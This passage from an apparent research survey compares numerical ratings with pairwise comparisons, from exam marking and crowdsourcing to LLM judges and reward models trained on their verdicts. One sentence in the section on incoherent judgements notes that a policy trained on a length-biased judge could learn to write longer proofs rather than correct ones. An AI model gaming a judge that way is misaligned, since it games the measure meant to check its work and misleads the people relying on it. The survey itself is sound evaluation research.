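If the correlation between markers is 0.53, averaging the marks of seven markers gives a reliability of 0.89. The reliability of pooled comparisons therefore cannot show that a single comparison is a better judgement than a single mark.

Adaptive pairing makes the problem worse. Software uses the results so far to pair scripts that seem close in quality, so that judges don't waste time on obvious cases. When a separate group of examiners compared the 150 GCSE essays this way, the reported reliability was 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs. Yet the adaptive scores predicted the students' other results less well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.58 instead of 0.57 and 0.61. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the adaptive reliability is biased upwards. This is probably because scripts that win early by luck are then mostly paired with other winners, and unlucky scripts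 with other losers. The two groups are seldom compared again, so little corrects the gap between their scores, and the reliability formula treats it as a real difference in quality.

Holmes and colleagues describe an earlier study of geography essays that shows the same warning sign. The study used adaptive pairing and reported very high reliability, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with the ordinary marks.

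### Noise per judgement

The exam studies measure accuracy against marks or other exam results, which are themselves human judgements. Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and some of the tasks had factual answers. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to compare items, then converted the numbers into orderings by subtracting one from another. For tasks with known answers, they counted wrong orderings. For the other tasks, they counted how often workers disagreed, which is a weaker test because people who share a bias agree with one another.

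Orderings derived from numerical ratings usually contained more errors than direct comparisons, and sometimes many more. In Benton and Gallacher's study, by contrast, orderings derived from marks worked as well as real comparisons. The raters may explain the difference, since the trained examiners had a mark scheme and spent minutes on each essay, while workers on Mechanical Turk often answer quickly and have no shared scale.

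A noisier method can still give better estimates if each judgement contains more information. Shah and colleagues' theorem makes this trade-off precise. Suppose annotators make n ratings, spread evenly over d answers, and the noise in each rating has standard deviation σ(rating). Each answer gets n/d ratings, so the squared error in its average is σ(rating)² divided by n/d. Adding this up over all d answers gives

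total squared error from ratings = σ(rating)² × d²/n

For example, 1,000 ratings of ten answers with noise of 0.5 give a total of 0.025. For n comparisons under the Thurstone model, the theorem puts the smallest error that any method can guarantee between two limits:

low × σ(comparison)² × d²/n and high × σ(comparison)² × d²/n

Ratings are more accurate if σ(rating)² is less than low × σ(comparison)², and comparisons are more accurate if it is more than high × σ(comparison)². Between those values, the theorem does not determine which method is better. The factors "low" and "high" depend on how widely the answers vary in quality relative to the noise, but not on the number of answers, d, or the number of judgements, n. Both methods' errors scale with d²/n, so doubling the number of answers quadruples both, and collecting more judgements cannot change which method is better.

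Comparing two answers takes as much reading as rating both, but it yields only a winner. When the answers are almost equal in quality, a comparison under the Thurstone model carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about how far apart they are that two equally noisy ratings would. To make up for this, the comparison's noise has to be about 20% lower, since √(2/π) is roughly 0.80. If one answer is much better, the noise has to be lower still, because a predictable verdict provides little information.

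In one experiment, workers judged distances between cities. Their numerical estimates were much noisier than their comparisons, and the comparisons gave more accurate results. In another, workers judged the number of spelling mistakes in a passage. The two methods were about equally noisy, and the numerical estimates gave more accurate results.

A plausible explanation is evaluability, or how easily a quality can be judged without a comparison. A person can count the spelling mistakes in a single passage, but she may be able to tell which of two pairs of cities is farther apart with little idea of either distance in miles. The best method for judging model answers may likewise depend on the criterion. An annotator can count how many of eight required facts a single answer contains, but she would probably find it harder to rate the clarity of its explanation consistently.

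Simulations also favour comparison for subjective tasks. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) found that comparisons usually classified items more accurately than a majority vote when simulated annotators differed in their views. But simulated annotators make only the kinds of error that researchers build into them, and the study tested comparisons against votes on categories, not numerical ratings.

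### Information that a ranking throws away

A common reason for discarding scores and keeping only the order is that people use rating scales differently. Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that scores can still be useful even if each reviewer's scale is distorted in an unknown way. They assume only that a reviewer always gives a better item a higher score.

In their example, item 1 has a true value of 4 and item 2 a true value of 7. Reviewer 1 would score them 1 and 5, and Reviewer 2 would score them 6 and 8. Each reviewer sees just one item, assigned at random, so there are two equally likely outcomes:

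| Assignment | Score for item 1 | Score for item 2 | Item with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 gets item 1, Reviewer 2 gets item 2 | 1 | 8 | Item 2 (correct) |
| Reviewer 1 gets item 2, Reviewer 2 gets item 1 | 6 | 5 | Item 1 (wrong) |

Choosing the higher score is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can guarantee more than this for every possible pair of reviewers. A rule with some randomness can. It chooses the higher-scored item with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the gap between the scores, for example

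w = gap / (1 + gap)

In the first outcome, the gap is 7, so w is 0.875 and the rule picks the correct item about 94% of the time. In the second, the gap is 1, so w is 0.5 and the rule picks the correct item 25% of the time. On average, it is right 59% of the time.

The rule always beats a coin toss because the gap between the scores is larger when they favour the better item than when they favour the worse one. Both reviewers would score the better item higher, so the sum of their scores for it must also be higher. Item 2, the better item, has a total of 13 and item 1 has a total of 7. The difference of 6 equals the gap when the scores favour the better item minus the gap when they favour the worse one, 7 − 1. Since this difference is always positive, the first gap must be larger. Wang and Shah show that the result still holds if random noise affects the scores.

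The guaranteed improvement over random guessing may be very small in practice. If Reviewer 2 added 1,000 to every score, both gaps would be huge, w would be close to 1, and the rule would be right barely more than half the time. The rule also does worse than simply choosing the higher score when reviewers are well calibrated. If both reported the true values of 4 and 7, choosing the higher score would always be right, while the random rule would be right only 87.5% of the time.

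In the example, each reviewer sees only one item and has nothing to compare it with, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than chance. Under Wang and Shah's assumption, any reviewer who saw both items would rank them correctly, so the example also doesn't show that ratings beat comparisons by people who have seen both. Wang and Shah's result for longer lists, where each reviewer scores two items out of many, supports ratings more strongly. Their method keeps every reviewer's order and uses the scores only to decide between neighbouring items whose order the rankings don't determine. This method is more likely to recover the complete ranking than any method that uses the orders alone.

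All these results assume that, apart from any random noise, people rate better items above worse ones, which critics of single-item ratings dispute. In Hsee's dinnerware experiment, students who saw only one set offered less for the set with more usable dishes. Wang and Shah assume that a reviewer may use the scale harshly, generously or erratically, but puts a better item below a worse one only through random noise. They also exclude quick online tasks, where people's scores may not match their own rankings.

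### Language models that score and compare

LLM judges can be tested on thousands of items, and a computer can check some of their verdicts. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, to tasks that required a proof written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In four of the five categories, Lean confirmed which answer was correct. In the fifth, the incorrect answer used ordinary Python code instead of a Lean proof.

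Each model scored the proofs separately and also compared them in both orders. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Judge | Separate scores | Comparison, correct proof first | Comparison, correct proof second | Average of the two orders | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 85.0 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 45.7 |
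| GPT-5.2 | 48.9 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 48.3 | 44.4 | 46.4 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 13.7 | 94.9 | 9.8 | 52.4 | 9.4 |

Which method appears more accurate depends on how comparisons are measured. Ulusan and colleagues use the last column, by which all five models did better when scoring. But that measure requires a model to be right in both orders, which happens only 25% of the time if it guesses. If one instead shows each pair once, in a random order, the relevant figure is the average in the fifth column, and by that measure four of the five models did better when comparing. The measure for scoring is also strict, since it counts a tie as an error.

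DeepSeek-Prover's results show why the order of the proofs matters. It almost always chose the first proof, so its average of 52.4% reflects position bias rather than an ability to tell good proofs from bad ones. Random order would turn this bias into noise, leaving comparisons with almost no information.

Ties account for much of the difference in another test. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When it scored the answers from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, only 3.9% tied. With ties counted as half right, the scores agreed with the reference labels 60.5% of the time and the comparisons 80.6%.

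GPT-5 could often tell apart answers to which it had given the same score. The reference labels favoured one answer in 3,662 of the tied pairs, and GPT-5's comparisons picked that answer 78.5% of the time. When each method was judged on the pairs it decided, comparisons were also more accurate (81.1%) than ratings (75.2%), even though they decided many more close cases. The reference labels are scores that came with the dataset, so these figures measure agreement with another judgement of quality rather than with an objective fact.

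Comparisons lost their advantage in a stricter test, in which the judge had to pick the best of four answers and Landesberg accounted for the amount of computation. Four answers need four scores but six comparisons, and comparing every pair did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

A stronger model can score less accurately than a weaker one. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two language models, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, judge written descriptions of a lander's performance, and checked their verdicts against a reward calculated by a formula. Both models were more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring them. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite at comparing but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring, where it gave so many descriptions a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs tied. Some of the apparent errors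 arose because the formula treated landers that had come to rest differently from landers that had run out of time, which the stated goal did not clearly require.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, found a similar advantage for comparison in reward models that judge videos of robots. On 1,000 test items, the correlation with human ratings was 0.55 for their smaller model's comparisons and 0.42 for its scores. For an earlier model of the same size, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.38, respectively. Accuracy was measured against human ratings, so an error that people and models share would count as accuracy.

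### Accurate judgements can still be incoherent

Accuracy limits incoherence, because every cycle of comparisons contains at least one wrong verdict. But at the Physics examiners' 78% accuracy, many cycles are still possible, and average accuracy doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern.

In Ulusan and colleagues' test, the accuracy of CompassJudger-14B, a model built to judge other models' answers, varied widely with the kind of incorrect answer. It was right in both orders on 35.2% of all pairs, but on 100% of pairs when the incorrect answer was Python code and only 2% when it was a long, sophisticated-looking proof. It gave the same verdict in both orders for 76% of all pairs, so position probably does not explain most of these failures. Length or apparent sophistication seems to have been a distractor feature. A policy trained on the model's verdicts could learn to write longer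 proofs instead of correct ones.

A judge with such a habit can still be coherent. If it always prefers the longer proof, its comparisons are transitive and its scores may agree with them, even though length is the wrong basis for ranking proofs. Making judgements consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. For their larger robot reward model, Wang, Zhan and colleagues changed the training scores that contradicted comparisons and trained the model further. Agreement between its scores and its comparisons rose from 63.7% to 73.6%, while its overall accuracy measure rose only from 77.2 to 77.5.

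Testing for coherence requires a different design from testing for accuracy. Gill and Bramley showed each examiner each script only once, so that memories of earlier comparisons could not affect later ones. But an examiner's choices can form a cycle only if she sees each of three scripts twice, so their experiment could not have revealed intransitive preferences.

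## How far ratings and comparisons of model answers disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same answers and found that the two protocols disagreed about roughly 60% of pairs. That figure overstates the contradiction, because in most of the disagreements one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner, and ordinary noise could account for many of the rest.

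### The 60% figure

Bansal and colleagues collected five answers to each of 5,200 instructions from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. GPT-3.5 rated 24,600 answers individually from 1 to 7 and compared 46,500 pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made another 6,000 judgements under the same guidelines, which listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as the qualities to consider. Later models have far surpassed both Alpaca-7B and GPT-3.5.

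One group of 13 people rated answers and a separate group of 13 compared them. The second group could call two answers "equally good/bad", but the form asked them to do so sparingly. Bansal and colleagues then combined three people's judgements for each item, rounding the average score to a whole number for ratings and taking the majority verdict for comparisons.

To set the protocols side by side, they turned each pair of ratings into a verdict. The answer with the higher score won, and equal scores made a tie. They counted a pair as consistent only if this verdict exactly matched the comparison. The results for 500 pairs judged by people, as percentages of all pairs, were:

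| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 wins | Comparison: answer 2 wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| Ratings: answer 1 wins | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| Ratings: answer 2 wins | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| Total | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 100 |

Ratings and pairwise comparisons agreed on 40.6% of answer pairs (13.3% + 13.1% + 14.2%) and disagreed on the other 59.4%. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, and GPT-4's on 50%.

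### Ties and reversals

The 59.4% combines outright contradictions with cases in which only one protocol registered a difference. The following arithmetic, which goes beyond what Bansal and colleagues calculated, separates the two:

1. The protocols named opposite winners in 7.8% + 6.4% = 14.2% of pairs.
2. One protocol gave a tie and the other a winner in 12.4% + 15.1% + 8.2% + 9.3% = 45.0% of pairs. This is about three-quarters of the inconsistency.
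3. Both protocols named a winner in 41.5% of pairs. They named opposite winners in 14.2/41.5, or 34%, of these.

Ties on a coarse scale are weak evidence of incoherence, and the scores in this study left little room to distinguish between answers. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and people gave many of them a 7. Rounding the averages would have created more ties. For example, if three people score one answer 5, 5 and 6 and another 4, 5 and 5, the averages of 5.33 and 4.67 both round to 5.

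GPT-3.5's ties in comparisons arose differently, because its instructions required it to choose one of the two answers. Bansal and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when GPT-3.5's choice changed with the order, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. When GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time.

Setting ties aside makes the contradiction look smaller, but the agreement that remains is weak too. Suppose the ratings had no connection at all with the comparisons, while the totals in the table stayed the same. The two protocols would still agree by chance in

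0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 33% of pairs

The observed agreement of 40.6% is not much higher than chance. It comes to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For GPT-3.5 the score is only 0.06, because its many ties raise the agreement expected by chance to 38%.

### What noise would produce

Weak agreement could mean that people want different things from an answer when they rate and when they compare. It could also mean that both kinds of judgement are noisy. The Thurstone model gives an idea of how much disagreement noise alone can cause. Suppose that one answer is better than the other by 1 unit, that the noise in each perception has a standard deviation of 1, and that rater offsets also have a standard deviation of 1. Different people rate the two answers. If one ignores ties, the calculation runs as follows:

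1. In a comparison, the offset cancels. The difference between two perceptions has a standard deviation of √2, so the better answer wins with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%.
2. In single-item ratings, the offsets do not cancel. Each score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the difference between two scores has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The better answer scores higher with probability Φ(1/2), or 69%.
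3. The protocols name opposite winners when exactly one of them is right. This happens with probability 0.76 × 0.31 + 0.24 × 0.69, or about 40%.

Every annotator in this example judges the same underlying quality and has coherent preferences, but ratings and comparisons still disagree more often than the 34% in the human data.

Bansal and colleagues pooled three judgements per item, which reduces noise, so a fairer baseline pools them as well:

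| Judgements per item | Quality gap | Comparisons right | Ratings right | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 76% | 69% | 40% |
| Three | 1 | 86% | 81% | 28% |
| Three | 0.8 | 80% | 76% | 35% |

The last row comes close to the observed rate. Small gaps are plausible because the same model wrote all five answers to each instruction. But the values in the table are only illustrative, so they show that noise could produce the reversals but don't establish that it did.

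Bansal and colleagues also checked how well a fourth person's comparison matched the majority of the first three, giving a full mark for the same verdict and half a mark if only one of the two was a tie. The average was 62.7%. Scoring the table of ratings and comparisons by the same rule gives 40.6% + 45.0%/2, or 63.1%. Ratings thus matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparison matched other people's. However, pooled ratings are less noisy than a single person's choice, so they should have matched better if the protocol made no difference. The protocol may therefore still have some effect.

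The reversals also tended to involve answers of similar quality. The human ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both protocols produced the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they produced opposite winners. For GPT-3.5, the two averages were 1.22 and 1.12. Its scores were whole numbers, so an average of 1.12 means at least 88% of its reversals had a one-point gap. Either noise or a small systematic effect of the protocol would produce this pattern, since both can reverse a narrow lead more easily than a wide one.

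### Reasons that people gave

Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain their judgements of 100 answers to 50 instructions. Three people judged each item, and again nobody used both protocols. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about "peeling" in 15 to 30 words, mentioning PersonX and PersonY once each. The first answer was a short question without a blank. The second was a rambling story in which the two people peel an orange and share the juice, and it broke nearly every rule in the instruction.

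Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the story over the short question. One of them said the story "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found the other answer boring. The people who rated the answers individually gave the short question 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2. In their explanations, they mostly listed the rules each answer had broken.

The explanations suggest that the raters checked each answer against the instruction, while the people comparing paid more attention to how the answers differed. This is compatible with evaluability, since a list of explicit rules gives a rater the standard that is usually missing when an answer is judged alone. It is less compatible with the idea that seeing two answers improves judgement. According to the abstract, annotators rated denser answers higher and favoured accuracy when they compared, but in this example the people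 comparing favoured the denser answer.

A second reversal looks more like chance. The instruction asked for a question about how often an event happens, and both answers were decent. The first scored 6, 7 and 5, and the second scored 7, 6 and 7. Their averages round to 6 and 7, but two of three people chose the first answer in the comparison. The ratings would have tied if one rater had given the second answer a 6 instead of a 7, and the protocols would have agreed if one of the two people who chose the first answer had chosen the second.

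Length does not seem to explain the disagreement. In the human comparisons, chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and scores did not rise steadily with length. Bansal and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the study could hardly have detected a preference for very long ones.

### Changing only the display

In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues separated the effect of seeing a second answer from the effect of choosing between answers instead of scoring them. They showed both answers together but kept the 1-to-7 scale. For 58% of pairs, these scores were inconsistent with those given when each answer was shown alone. The researchers do not specify whether people or GPT-3.5 gave the scores.

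The test isolates the effect of the display because both conditions use the same response scale. If switching from a number to a choice had caused most of the disagreement in the main experiment, keeping the number should have removed it, but the disagreement rate stayed the same. This result agrees with Hsee's pricing experiments, in which only the display changed.

The test did not include a retest, meaning a second round of separate ratings of the same answers. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the 58% comes from the display and how much from asking twice. In the noise model above, two rounds of single ratings by different people would produce opposite winners in 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 43%, of pairs, even with no change in the display. A retest rate of 58% would mean that showing the second answer on the screen had no measurable effect on the amount of disagreement, while a rate of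 30% would mean the effect was large. Ghafouri and colleagues found in the PRISM data that people change their scores for identical answers, so the retest rate is unlikely to be zero.

Having the same people rate and compare would remove another source of disagreement. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with Chinese paintings instead of model answers. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 works on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each expert scored every painting of their assigned type from 1 to 5 on each of these five criteria and compared 612 pairs, with ties allowed.

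Experts agreed with one another more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and comparisons did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. Comparisons had an advantage because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per quality but received only one score from each expert. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when they equalised the number of judgements. The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

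This is good evidence that ratings contain extra variation between people. It fits the noise baseline, in which rater offsets make ratings less accurate than comparisons. But a test of individual incoherence would need to measure how often one expert's scores contradicted her own choices, and a gap between two levels of agreement does not show that.

### Each reward model wins under its own protocol

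Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the choice of protocol affects a trained system's answers. They had too few human judgements for training, so they used GPT-3.5's. They trained one reward model on its ratings with a squared-error loss and another on its comparisons with the logistic loss, leaving out ties. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, a method called best-of-n (here n = 64).

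People judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, by both protocols. A win counted as 1 and a tie as half:

| Answer | Win rate when people compared | Gain over a single Alpaca-7B answer | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer from Alpaca-7B | 33.9% | – | – |
| Best of 64, reward model trained on ratings | 39.2% | +5.3 points | +5.0 points |
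| Best of 64, reward model trained on comparisons | 45.1% | +11.2 points | +4.3 points |

Each reward model did better when people evaluated it with the same kind of feedback it was trained on. The model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared answers, and the model trained on ratings led by 0.7 points when they rated them.

The second lead, 0.7 points, is too small to distinguish from chance. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3, assuming they are independent. The first lead, 5.9 points, is about two standard errors, and the second is about a quarter of one. The human evaluation gives moderate evidence that training on comparisons helps when people judge by comparison, but almost none that training on ratings helps when they judge by rating.

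The pattern is clearer in further tests with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. In two of them, Bansal and colleagues used a different language model, RoBERTa-Large, as the starting point for the reward models. In a third, they used the original reward models to choose answers and then trained Alpaca-7B to imitate those answers:

| Test | GPT-3.5 compares: trained on ratings / on comparisons | GPT-3.5 rates: trained on ratings / on comparisons |
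|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, a different loss for each | 43.9% / 47.3% | 47.7% / 42.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, the same loss for both | 45.0% / 47.3% | 46.0% / 42.0% |
| Alpaca-7B trained on the chosen answers | 42.0% / 43.3% | 44.0% / 43.0% |

Bansal and colleagues also turned the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the logistic loss. The pattern persisted, as the middle row shows, so the difference between squared error and the logistic loss does not explain it. The data must have differed in some way that the reward models could learn.

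The repeated crossover suggests that GPT-3.5 systematically favoured somewhat different answers when it rated and when it compared. If its ratings and comparisons were both noisy measures of the same quality, the better reward model should be better under both protocols. However, the tests are not independent, since GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the evaluations, and some of the margins are only a point or two. The results are also better evidence of how GPT-3.5 judges answers than of how people do.

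The experiment implies that a developer who trains a model on comparisons and also evaluates it by comparison may see an improvement that would not appear in ratings.

### When the same annotators do both

The *HelpSteer2-Preference* project of Wang and colleagues differs from the study by Bansal and colleagues in almost every respect that affects agreement, since the same annotators scored and compared the answers in one sitting, with both answers in view. Their ratings and comparisons matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. When annotators strongly preferred an answer, its helpfulness score was three or four points higher in 93.4% of cases. When they slightly preferred it, the scores differed by one point in 58.0% of cases.

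Part of that agreement comes from the procedure. Someone who has just scored two answers 4 and 2 is unlikely to then choose the second. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. These two steps raised agreement between annotators on preferences from 0.489 to 0.843, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The high correlation shows that ratings and comparisons can be consistent under favourable conditions, but not which of those conditions matters most.

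Even so, when Wang and colleagues turned the difference between two scores into a preference, much as Bansal and colleagues had done, they found the results "comparatively lackluster" for training reward models on comparisons. They suspected that annotators who rate answers individually apply different expectations from those who rank them. But these annotators had both answers in front of them when they gave the scores, so a simpler explanation is that converting scores into preferences loses detail. The two helpfulness scores were equal in about 27% of tasks, and annotators still had a consistent preference in nearly half of those, so the conversion loses a preference in about 12% of all tasks.

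Using both kinds of data worked better than converting one into the other. Wang and colleagues built their best reward model by training it first to predict helpfulness scores and then on comparisons. With the loss that gives strong preferences more weight, the second step raised accuracy on RewardBench from 93.0% to 93.7%. Moving the model's parameters further in the direction the second step had moved them raised accuracy to 94.1%. With the plain logistic loss, however, the second step lowered accuracy slightly, to 92.7%.

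The gains are small, but they would be hard to explain if ratings and comparisons measured conflicting things. Further training on comparisons that contradicted the scores should have undone part of what the model had learned. In this dataset, the comparisons seem mainly to have added distinctions that a five-point scale missed.

Zhao and colleagues similarly combined ratings and comparisons. They used comparisons to order the paintings, and they fixed the positions of scores 1 to 5 using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Two statistical methods for turning comparisons into scores then ordered 98.5% of pairs the same way. The fixed points supply the absolute scale that comparisons lack. Without them, the average difference between the two methods' scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points.

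### Coarse scales and ties in LLM judges

Later studies have measured the same disagreement in LLM judges. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had several models judge 10,800 pairs of answers to difficult or varied questions. Each model scored the answers singly from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The researchers counted a conflict if the scores and the comparison gave different results, including a tie under one and a winner under the other. They also looked for violations of transitivity within groups of four answers. The table gives both rates, before and after two changes to the procedure:

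| Judge | Conflicts | Conflicts after changes | Groups of four with a violation | Groups after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

These conflict rates are far below the 58% for GPT-3.5. Better judges may be one reason, and the choice of answers may be another. Bansal and colleagues paired answers from a single weak model, while Wang, Song and colleagues took answers from many models and balanced the set so that every score from 1 to 5 was equally common. Wang, Song and colleagues' pairs should therefore differ widely in quality more often, and both protocols can detect wide differences.

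The rate of transitivity violations depends on group size, because larger groups contain more triples of answers. A group of four contains four triples, so GPT-4o's 11.7% could arise if only about 3% of triples contained a violation. A group of five contains ten triples, and the rate for groups of that size was 24.3%.

Most of the violations are not cycles. Typically, the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers C to A. A judge with a stable ordering would do the same if it called a tie whenever two answers were less than 1 point apart. If A, B and C had qualities of 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2, A would tie with B and B with C, but C would beat A by 1.2 points. The definition of a circular violation is also broad, since it includes cases where A beats B, B beats C, and A only ties with C.

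The two changes preserve information that the usual procedure discards. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and developers normally keep only the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both get a 4, although their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang, Song and colleagues asked for scores out of 100 and used the probability-weighted average. For comparisons, they added up each verdict's probability across the two orders in which the answers were shown and took the most likely verdict, instead of declaring a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order.

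Reducing the number of ties tends to reduce violations that consist of ties, whether or not the judgements improve. But the new verdicts also matched the reference labels slightly more often (81.5% instead of 78.7% for GPT-4o), so the procedure did not just break ties at random. Conflicts between scores and comparisons fell by less. For GPT-4o, four-fifths of them remained, so a coarse scale cannot fully explain them.

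A finer scale does not always reduce ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and in 20% on a 99-point scale. The judge apparently kept using a small set of numbers on the longer scale, much as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's test. Among the pairs that tied on the nine-point scale, the average score, weighted by the probability the judge gave each number, picked the better answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many ties therefore hide a preference that shows in the judge's probabilities even when it rates each answer separately.

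More capable models are not reliably more consistent. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had fewer conflicts than GPT-4o, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was more consistent than a 27-billion-parameter one. The worst result came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for step-by-step reasoning. Its conflict rate was 58.8%, twice the original model's, and 44.6% of its groups of four contained a violation. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics weakened its ability to judge, but this is a guess based on one model and may not apply to newer reasoning models.

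### Newer judges and close pairs

Ties and close calls are also prominent in tests of more recent judges. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, cite earlier work in which ties accounted for 85–90% of transitivity violations. They had six models, including two from the GPT-5.4 family, compare texts that people had already ranked. One set contained 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and another contained 200 student essays with human scores. These texts are not model answers, but they come with an independent human measure of how far apart two texts are, which most collections of model answers lack.

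Brocai and Becker found no full cycles in the triples they examined, for any of the judges. The violations almost all involved ties, which again meant verdicts that changed when the texts swapped places. The table gives results for the school texts. "Close" and "far" refer to the quarter of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in the human ranking:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, close pairs | Same verdict in both orders, far pairs | Triples with two ties and a winner | Correlation with human ranking |
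|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 9.5% | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 4.1% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 7.8% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 27.2% | 0.68 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its choice on 91% of close pairs when their order was swapped, almost always choosing whichever text came first. Yet the ranking built from its comparisons matched the human ranking nearly as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did. Across all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the accuracy of the ranking correlated strongly with consistency on far pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on close pairs (0.25).

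Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model. If two texts' scores differ by 0.1, the better text should win 52% of the time, so a reversed verdict is nearly as likely as the expected one and is weak evidence that the judge made a mistake. If the scores differ by 3, the better text should win 95% of the time, and a reversal is strong evidence of a mistake. An overall rate of inconsistency counts both reversals equally. The same objection applies to the 60% figure, since Bansal and colleagues counted every mismatched pair equally, however far apart the answers were.

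The explanation applies only to random errors. If a judge decides most close comparisons by a distractor feature, its errors will not average out. Gemma-3-4B's bias toward the first text is harmless only because Brocai and Becker showed each pair in both orders.

Forced choices between nearly equal answers can also create a disagreement with ratings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, and the scores within a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively. When the same models had to pick a winner, their choice changed from one attempt to the next on many questions where the scores were almost equal. A researcher who asked only once would record a clear preference where the ratings showed none, and might take it for a real difference that the scores did not capture.

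Whether a tie hides a real difference depends on the task. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested how well language models recognise which of two passages better answers a search query. Between 24% and 45% of pairs ended in a tie because the model's verdict changed when the passages were swapped, and ties were more common when the passages were closer in relevance. The models seldom chose the worse passage in both orders, so most of their errors were ties on pairs where human assessors had marked a difference.

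Scores can also fail in the opposite way, by missing differences that a comparison might detect. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted each model's single scores for replies to hate speech into verdicts on pairs and measured their agreement with reference labels. Many models gave every reply the same score, so all their pairs were ties and their agreement fell to chance. Qwen 2.5 72B did vary its scores when it judged the coherence of replies to the same post, and those scores agreed with the labels better than its comparisons did (0.353 against 0.245, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across all the models, scoring and comparing did not differ significantly in agreement with the labels (p = .073 for replies to the same post and p = .188 for replies to different posts).

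## What a reward model does with inconsistent judgements

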